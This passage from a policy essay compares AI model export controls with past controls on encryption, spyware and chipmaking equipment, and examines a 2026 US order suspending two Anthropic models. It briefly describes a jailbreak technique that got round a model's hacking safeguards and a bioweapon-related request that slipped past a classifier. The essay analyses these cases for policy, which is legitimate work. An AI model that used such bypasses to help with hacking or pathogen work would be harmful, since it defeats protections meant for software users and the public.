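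Chipmaking machines are a better case for control than chips because they also need servicing. The committee found that gaps in the rules on after-sale repairs and checks let Chinese chip plants keep restricted machines running. If so, closing those gaps would reduce the value of machines China already has, which was not possible with the machines in Leningrad. An article in Just Security argues that controls on this equipment still impose meaningful costs and delays but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

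### Published weights and published encryption

Downloadable weights are close to the encryption software of the 1990s. Anyone can copy them, no customer needs to apply for anything, and the publisher can't get them back. Even the law has treated the two alike. Officials in the 1990s left printed source code outside the export rules. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the American rule of January 2025 on model weights excluded models whose weights were public. (The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.)

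Model weights cost more to use than encryption software. PGP ran on an ordinary computer, but Kimi K3, at one byte per parameter, would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips. The chips would cost about $875,000 at the price implied by smuggling cases. That cost would stop most individuals from running the model at home, though they could rent the chips or choose a smaller model.

One programmer could write PGP from techniques in the open literature, whereas only a few companies can train a leading model. A government could therefore try to influence whether those companies publish their models, which was hopeless for encryption because dozens of countries produced hundreds of products. Most of the relevant companies are Chinese, so Beijing has more influence over them than Washington does. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that China could restrict its companies' future models.

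In another respect, weights are harder to contain than encryption was. A PGP user had to persuade others to install it too, but one person can use a downloaded model alone. Many people have already switched to such models. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models, the leading ones of which can be downloaded, handled about 61 per cent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. OpenRouter's customers probably compare models more than most users do, so the share elsewhere may well be lower.

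Vermeer advises policymakers to be wary of schemes that rely heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights. For AI that is dangerous but easy to build, Vermeer suggests learning from genetic engineering instead. In the 1970s biologists voluntarily stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and laboratories everywhere observed the pause. In 1975 participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on restrictions for resuming the work. This worked because a fairly small community agreed about the danger. Biologists had less success restraining the editing of human embryos. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies, in breach of his country's regulations, and later received a three-year prison sentence. One determined person can still break a norm that nearly everyone respects, and a single release of model weights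 is enough to defeat controls on their distribution.

### Hosted models and spyware

A hosted model is closer to spyware, because the customer depends on the supplier for every answer. Its owner can cut a customer off, as the spyware vendor Paragon did in Italy, and the June 2026 order forced Anthropic to cut off everyone. CoCom restricted machines and blueprints, while the order restricted access to a running service, a change Woodward and Rogoyski describe as a shift "from controlling things to controlling relationships". Such a service has no obvious place in Vermeer's distinction between physical and non-physical assets, because it is as intangible as a published file but its owner can withhold it.

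Woodward and Rogoyski draw on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argue that a state at the hub of an economic network can cut others off or monitor what passes through it. Crypto AG let the American and German governments monitor foreign messages, which is a reason for governments today to be careful about what they ask a foreign AI model.

The main difficulty in restricting both spyware and hosted models is knowing who the customer is. The Atlantic Council compares spyware vendors that set up subsidiaries to escape one country's rules with the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which the Financial Times reports OpenAI and Google have supplied. The Council recommends tracking the people behind restricted companies as well as the company names.

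A spyware vendor, though, has few enough customers to know each of them. ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* points out that a platform with hundreds of millions of users can't separate them by citizenship unless it knows who every one of them is. AI companies have a stronger motive to check who their customers are, because a laboratory that distils a model is using its supplier to become a competitor, while a repressive government is a good customer for a spyware vendor. Distillation also has no real equivalent in the spyware trade. A laboratory can save a model's answers and train its own model on them, but a police force doesn't learn to write exploits by using spyware.

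Satellite navigation is another useful comparison. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, China built BeiDou, and Russia revived GLONASS. The three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars, and Galileo offered no service until 2016. By contrast, someone who loses access to a hosted AI model can switch the same day to an open-weight one that is only a few months behind.

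Withdrawing a hosted model therefore denies a customer only the difference between that model and the next best, and only until the next best catches up. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or merely decides who can use it easily. For most everyday uses it only decides who has easy access, but it did control the ability to write exploits for at least a few months in 2026, when the best American models did things that Kimi K3 could not.

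### When the tool supplies the skill

Past controls often worked partly because the people they were meant to stop lacked skill, as in Libya. An AI model is unusual among restricted tools because it may supply the skill needed to use the others. If so, a weak control on models would weaken controls on several other tools in the table.

How much skill an AI model supplies is still uncertain. Zhang and colleagues found large gains on computer-based biology tasks, but 47 of their 57 beginners had a technical background and could program. Hong and colleagues found no clear gain in a real laboratory in 2025. They think a demonstration may teach people to keep a culture sterile, or to judge by eye whether cells are healthy, better than text does. That would explain why their participants preferred YouTube, and it suggests that AI would help beginners more if it could show them what to do. Hong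 and colleagues also suspect that the usual tests of AI models, which experts write in technical language, exaggerate the benefit to a beginner.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still listed studies of how much models help would-be attackers as needed research.

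If AI does make beginners more skilled, controls on materials become more valuable. Suppose an attack has five steps. Three succeed 90 per cent of the time, and one that needs skill succeeds 30 per cent of the time. A control on materials cuts the fifth step's chance of success from 90 to 30 per cent, which lowers the chance of a successful attack from 20 to 7 per cent, or 13 percentage points. If AI advice raises the skilled step's chance of success to 60 per cent, the same control lowers the chance of a successful attack from 39 to 13 per cent, or 26 points. The control then prevents twice as many attacks as before, although more attacks also succeed despite it.

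### Objections to arguing from the past

Many scholars distrust comparisons like these. Hatz collects the usual objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are a single kind of weapon, while AI has uses across the whole economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies lead its development, and people disagree about its dangers more than they did about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Nor can anyone check what would have happened under a different policy.

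Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close resemblance. Nuclear history gives scholars a vocabulary for discussing deterrence, makes radical proposals easier to raise, and offers examples of what failed. The examples of failure seem the most useful, since working out why nuclear-style inspections would work poorly for software teaches us something about AI. But Hatz reviewed only works that draw explicit lessons for AI from nuclear history, so the 43 works probably don't include any by critics who think the comparison is worthless. This makes the review a poor guide to how often the analogy misleads, though it is still a good guide to how scholars use it.

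Researchers also dispute how AI differs from nuclear technology. Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear technology has hard lines between peaceful and military use, because a power station doesn't need bomb-grade uranium, whereas the same AI system could help to make a drug or a neurotoxin. Röhrlich disagrees, writing that most nuclear crises were about where the line lay and that governments had to negotiate it. Centrifuges support her view, since one plant can make either reactor fuel or bomb material. Governments and AI companies will have to negotiate a line for AI as well. It will be hard to apply, as shown by the reseller's customer whose orthopoxvirus proposal passed Anthropic's classifier.

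An AI model can also change from one type to another. LLaMA did when someone posted its restricted weights, and a hosted model would if someone stole its weights and posted them. Vermeer notes that leaks of nuclear secrets were irreversible too, but governments could still monitor fissile material and weapons tests. After a leak of weights, governments could still monitor chips, but this would help less with a model small enough to run on a laptop.

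## Is a delay worth what the control costs everyone else?

A control that delays its targets often burdens people it was never aimed at. In the 1990s, for example, honest customers got weaker, export-grade encryption. The American order of June 2026, which Cody cites as proof that AI controls cannot hold, makes this tradeoff easy to examine because it lasted less than three weeks and its effects on lawful users were immediately obvious.

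### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards against hacking requests and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went only to vetted organisations looking for flaws in their own software. At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The company couldn't check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

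Officials acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called the problem minor and refused to fix it. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a further motive, a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the order. If the suspicion was right, a nationality rule was an odd remedy, since such a group would already have evaded Anthropic's ban on use from China. Only the complete shutdown, which the letter did not ask for, would have ended the group's access.

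Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the Amazon technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company later tested older and weaker models on the same task. In one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model tested could do the same, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a commercial interest in getting Fable back on sale. If the results are right, blocking Fable did not deny an attacker who knew the technique anything. The tests don't rule out a broader technique that would have unlocked abilities other models lacked, and Anthropic expected somebody to find one eventually.

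On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos. Fable stayed unavailable until the department withdrew the whole order on 30 June. Users got it back the next day, after 19 days without it. They had been able to use it for three days before the order.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The company also promised officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, faster warning of jailbreaks (ways of getting round safeguards), and computing power for government tests. It began drafting a scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale rates jailbreaks by how far they take a user beyond existing tools, how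 many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. Anthropic says Amazon's discovery would score close to zero on the first criterion.

It is hard to say how much of this the order achieved, because Anthropic had already been working with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials to lift the restrictions.

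The legal basis was doubtful too. Mayer Brown says the letter relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department had never used that rule to require licences for every foreigner in the world. The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not one. A customer with staff in Canada sued, but the department withdrew the order while the suit was pending, so the courts may never settle the question. They also reached no final ruling in Daniel Bernstein's encryption case.

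The department also did not publish the letter or explain why it had singled out one company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, which led some people to suspect a grudge. Sacks denied that a grudge was involved.

### Restrict the tool or prepare for it

The June order was an improvised version of a policy that has serious advocates. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, sets out their reasoning in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. They argue that advanced AI could soon make it much easier to attack a power grid or release a new pathogen, that some people will try, and that nobody can reliably stop them at present. Because one success could kill thousands or millions, they conclude that the only safe course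 is to keep such models from spreading.

Toner thinks the clearest statement of this view is a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They propose tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models to counter terrorists and criminals. For rival states they rely on deterrence, in which each power knows that the others would sabotage its bid for dominance.

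Toner accepts every step of the argument except the conclusion. The best models cost more to train each year, but the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly. If better algorithms halve the necessary computing power every eight months, as one estimate suggests, an ability that first costs $100 million would cost about $12.5 million after two years and $1.6 million after four, even if chips got no cheaper. A government that wants to keep terrorists from a fixed ability would therefore have to watch more and more people, ever more closely. Toner asks readers to imagine that the uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion.

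Toner thinks controls make more sense when they target the frontier. A rule on chips can limit who assembles hundreds of thousands of them, though it can't stop someone from putting eight in a basement.

Toner would treat the gap between the best models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer" against misuse, a period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Governments could help power and water operators improve their security, or stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had made a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, arguing that controlling how AI spreads blocks good uses along with bad ones and becomes less feasible as more developers appear.

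Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more hostile to restriction. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that restricting AI makes society more fragile. If only a few companies may build powerful models, many products will depend on the same one, and a flaw in it will expose them all, just as flaws in Microsoft Windows exposed many computers to worms in the 2000s. A government that relies on restricting access to models is also poorly prepared when the weights leak.

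Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), points out that for years anyone has been able to download free programs that find software flaws far faster than people can. Defenders got more out of these programs than attackers because they had fuller access to the systems being tested. The essay gives three signs that a government intervention is extraordinary and needs a stronger justification: it acts on harm that has not happened, it burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal rulemaking process. The essay predates the June order, but the order shows all three signs.

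They admit the weak point in their case. Preparing society requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, which the US government manages badly. The register of fertiliser buyers, for example, is unfinished. Restricting a company can take only a letter from an official. A fair comparison would judge both restriction and preparation as governments practise them, and both would look worse.

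The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Toner supports keeping new models private for months or years before anything equivalent becomes public, and says that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only a delay of a year or two. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run. The two sides still disagree about how much intrusion a few months' delay justifies. The answer depends on the threat, because preparation works better against some threats than others. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, told TIME in 2024 that a virus can kill within days while a treatment can take years to deploy.

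### If spies will steal it anyway

Miotti was answering Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, whose July 2024 letter defended releasing model weights. Zuckerberg argued that closing models "will not work" because China is good at espionage and most technology companies are far from secure enough to keep it out. As a result, he argued, a few big companies and America's adversaries would have the closed models, while start-ups and universities went without. He thought governments and large firms would have enough computing power to defend themselves against ordinary criminals by using models of the same generation.

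RAND's view that the strongest state agencies are hard to keep out gives the claim about theft some support. But a state that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself, whereas publishing the model gives it to every criminal with the hardware to run it. Zuckerberg's argument shows at most that keeping a model closed fails against the few actors best able to steal it. Miotti said more bluntly that Zuckerberg admits hostile actors can steal the technology, "but his solution is to just give it to them for free". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, objected to relying on big defenders because some governments with plenty of computing power would use the models for repression, and poorer countries have little to defend themselves with.

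Meta had a commercial reason to give models away, since its rivals sell access to theirs. Its position has shifted, though. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" as AI approached superintelligence, according to Fortune (2025). Reuters reported that on 10 August 2026 Meta released a small open-weight model that runs on a home computer, and that Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers to open models to help them compete with Chinese ones. A few weeks earlier, more than 25 American companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, had urged Washington not to restrict open weights, according to SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side* (2026). By then the leading open models were Chinese, so the debate had shifted from concern about theft to concern about market share.

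### How long does a fix take?

A delay protects people only if they use the time to prepare. The best test of this so far is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview so they could repair their software.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, says that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in about the first month. Fixing flaws was much slower, at least in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Of 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to such projects, 75 had a fix. Some maintainers asked the company to report fewer because they couldn't keep up.

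The backlog of unfixed flaws, counting every severity, has grown since then. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects by 22 May and knew of fixes for 97. By 2 November the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026, updated regularly) showed 5,087 reported and 629 fixed. The fixed share had doubled to 12 per cent, but the number without a known fix had tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Many of the later reports were recent, but even if all 629 fixes had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, three-fifths of those flaws would have had no known fix more than five months later.

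Anthropic says it probably misses some fixes that maintainers make without announcing them. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, finds something "fishy" in the May figures and objects that Anthropic would not release the details. The company says it withholds them so that attackers can't use flaws that haven't been fixed.

A fix also does nothing until people install it. Citing Verizon's annual study of data breaches, SecurityWeek (2026) reports that the median time to install a fix everywhere it was needed rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 in 2025. Organisations completely fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on the American government's list of flaws attackers are known to use, down from 38 per cent.

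These figures can be used to estimate how much a longer delay would help. Suppose that criminals get a certain hacking ability 120 days after vetted defenders do, the short end of the British estimate of the open-weight lag, and that the defenders find a particular flaw on the first day. The software's maker takes two weeks to write a fix, which Anthropic gives as the average for the serious flaws that maintainers have fixed. Users then have 106 days to install it. If half of the remaining users install it every 43 days, 18 per cent will still be exposed when the criminals get the ability. Another 30 days of delay would cut that to 11 per cent.

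If only 12 per cent of flaws ever get a fix, though, the same 30-day delay reduces the share of openings that remain, across all flaws and users, from about 90 per cent to 89. Paying people to write fixes would then do far more good than a longer delay. Large companies are in a better position than volunteers because they can repair their own code. Businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

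The June order added at most 18 days of delay, but an organisation that received a fix on 12 June would, at the median pace, have finished installing it in late July. Delay no longer helps once a fix is public, because open-weight models can already turn published fixes into attacks, so organisations can only protect themselves by installing fixes faster.

Preparation takes longer in biology. The new American rules on DNA screening take full effect 11 months after publication, which is longer than any recent estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Those estimates come from general and hacking tests, though, and the lag in biology may be different.

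### Who pays for the delay

Anthropic said that the June order recalled a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", a figure that presumably counts everyone who had been offered it. Most of them lost little because they could go back to Opus 4.8 or use a competitor's product, the same substitutes that made the order weak. Firms that had built Fable into their own tools lost more. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised such firms to trace every program that might send requests to either model, work out which of their staff were foreign nationals, and check their contracts before switching to another model. They would have to repeat some of that work if another model came under the same kind of order.

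Mythos had no close substitute, so withholding it could in principle have hurt attackers most. But its lawful users were the people repairing software, and they lost it for two weeks, so the order took time away from the defenders a delay is meant to help. When access resumed on 26 June, Anthropic restored it only to a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it was still negotiating with the government over its other partners, including foreign ones.

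The new safeguards also place a lasting burden on legitimate users. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who slightly fools the classifier still doesn't reach anything dangerous. The classifier it added in June blocks more ordinary coding and debugging than before. Security professionals are affected most, because looking for a flaw to repair it resembles looking for one to exploit. According to its Project Glasswing page, Anthropic in October expanded the programme through which they can apply for looser safeguards, but a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project may not have the time or credentials to apply.

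Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said two days after the order that it showed the danger of relying too much on certain models. Earlier that month, the European Union had launched a plan to reduce its dependence on foreign technology. The order can't have caused the plan, but it probably increased support for it. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) points out that the order also undercut the administration's programme, created in July 2025, to sell allies complete packages of American AI.

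Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models, especially the downloadable ones, would be an attractive back-up for some purposes. But he said no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to make Washington hesitate. No published figures show how many foreign customers left because of the order. The risk for Washington is that its next order won't reach customers who leave, because American officials can't switch off a copy of a Chinese model on a server in Toronto as they can a model in California.
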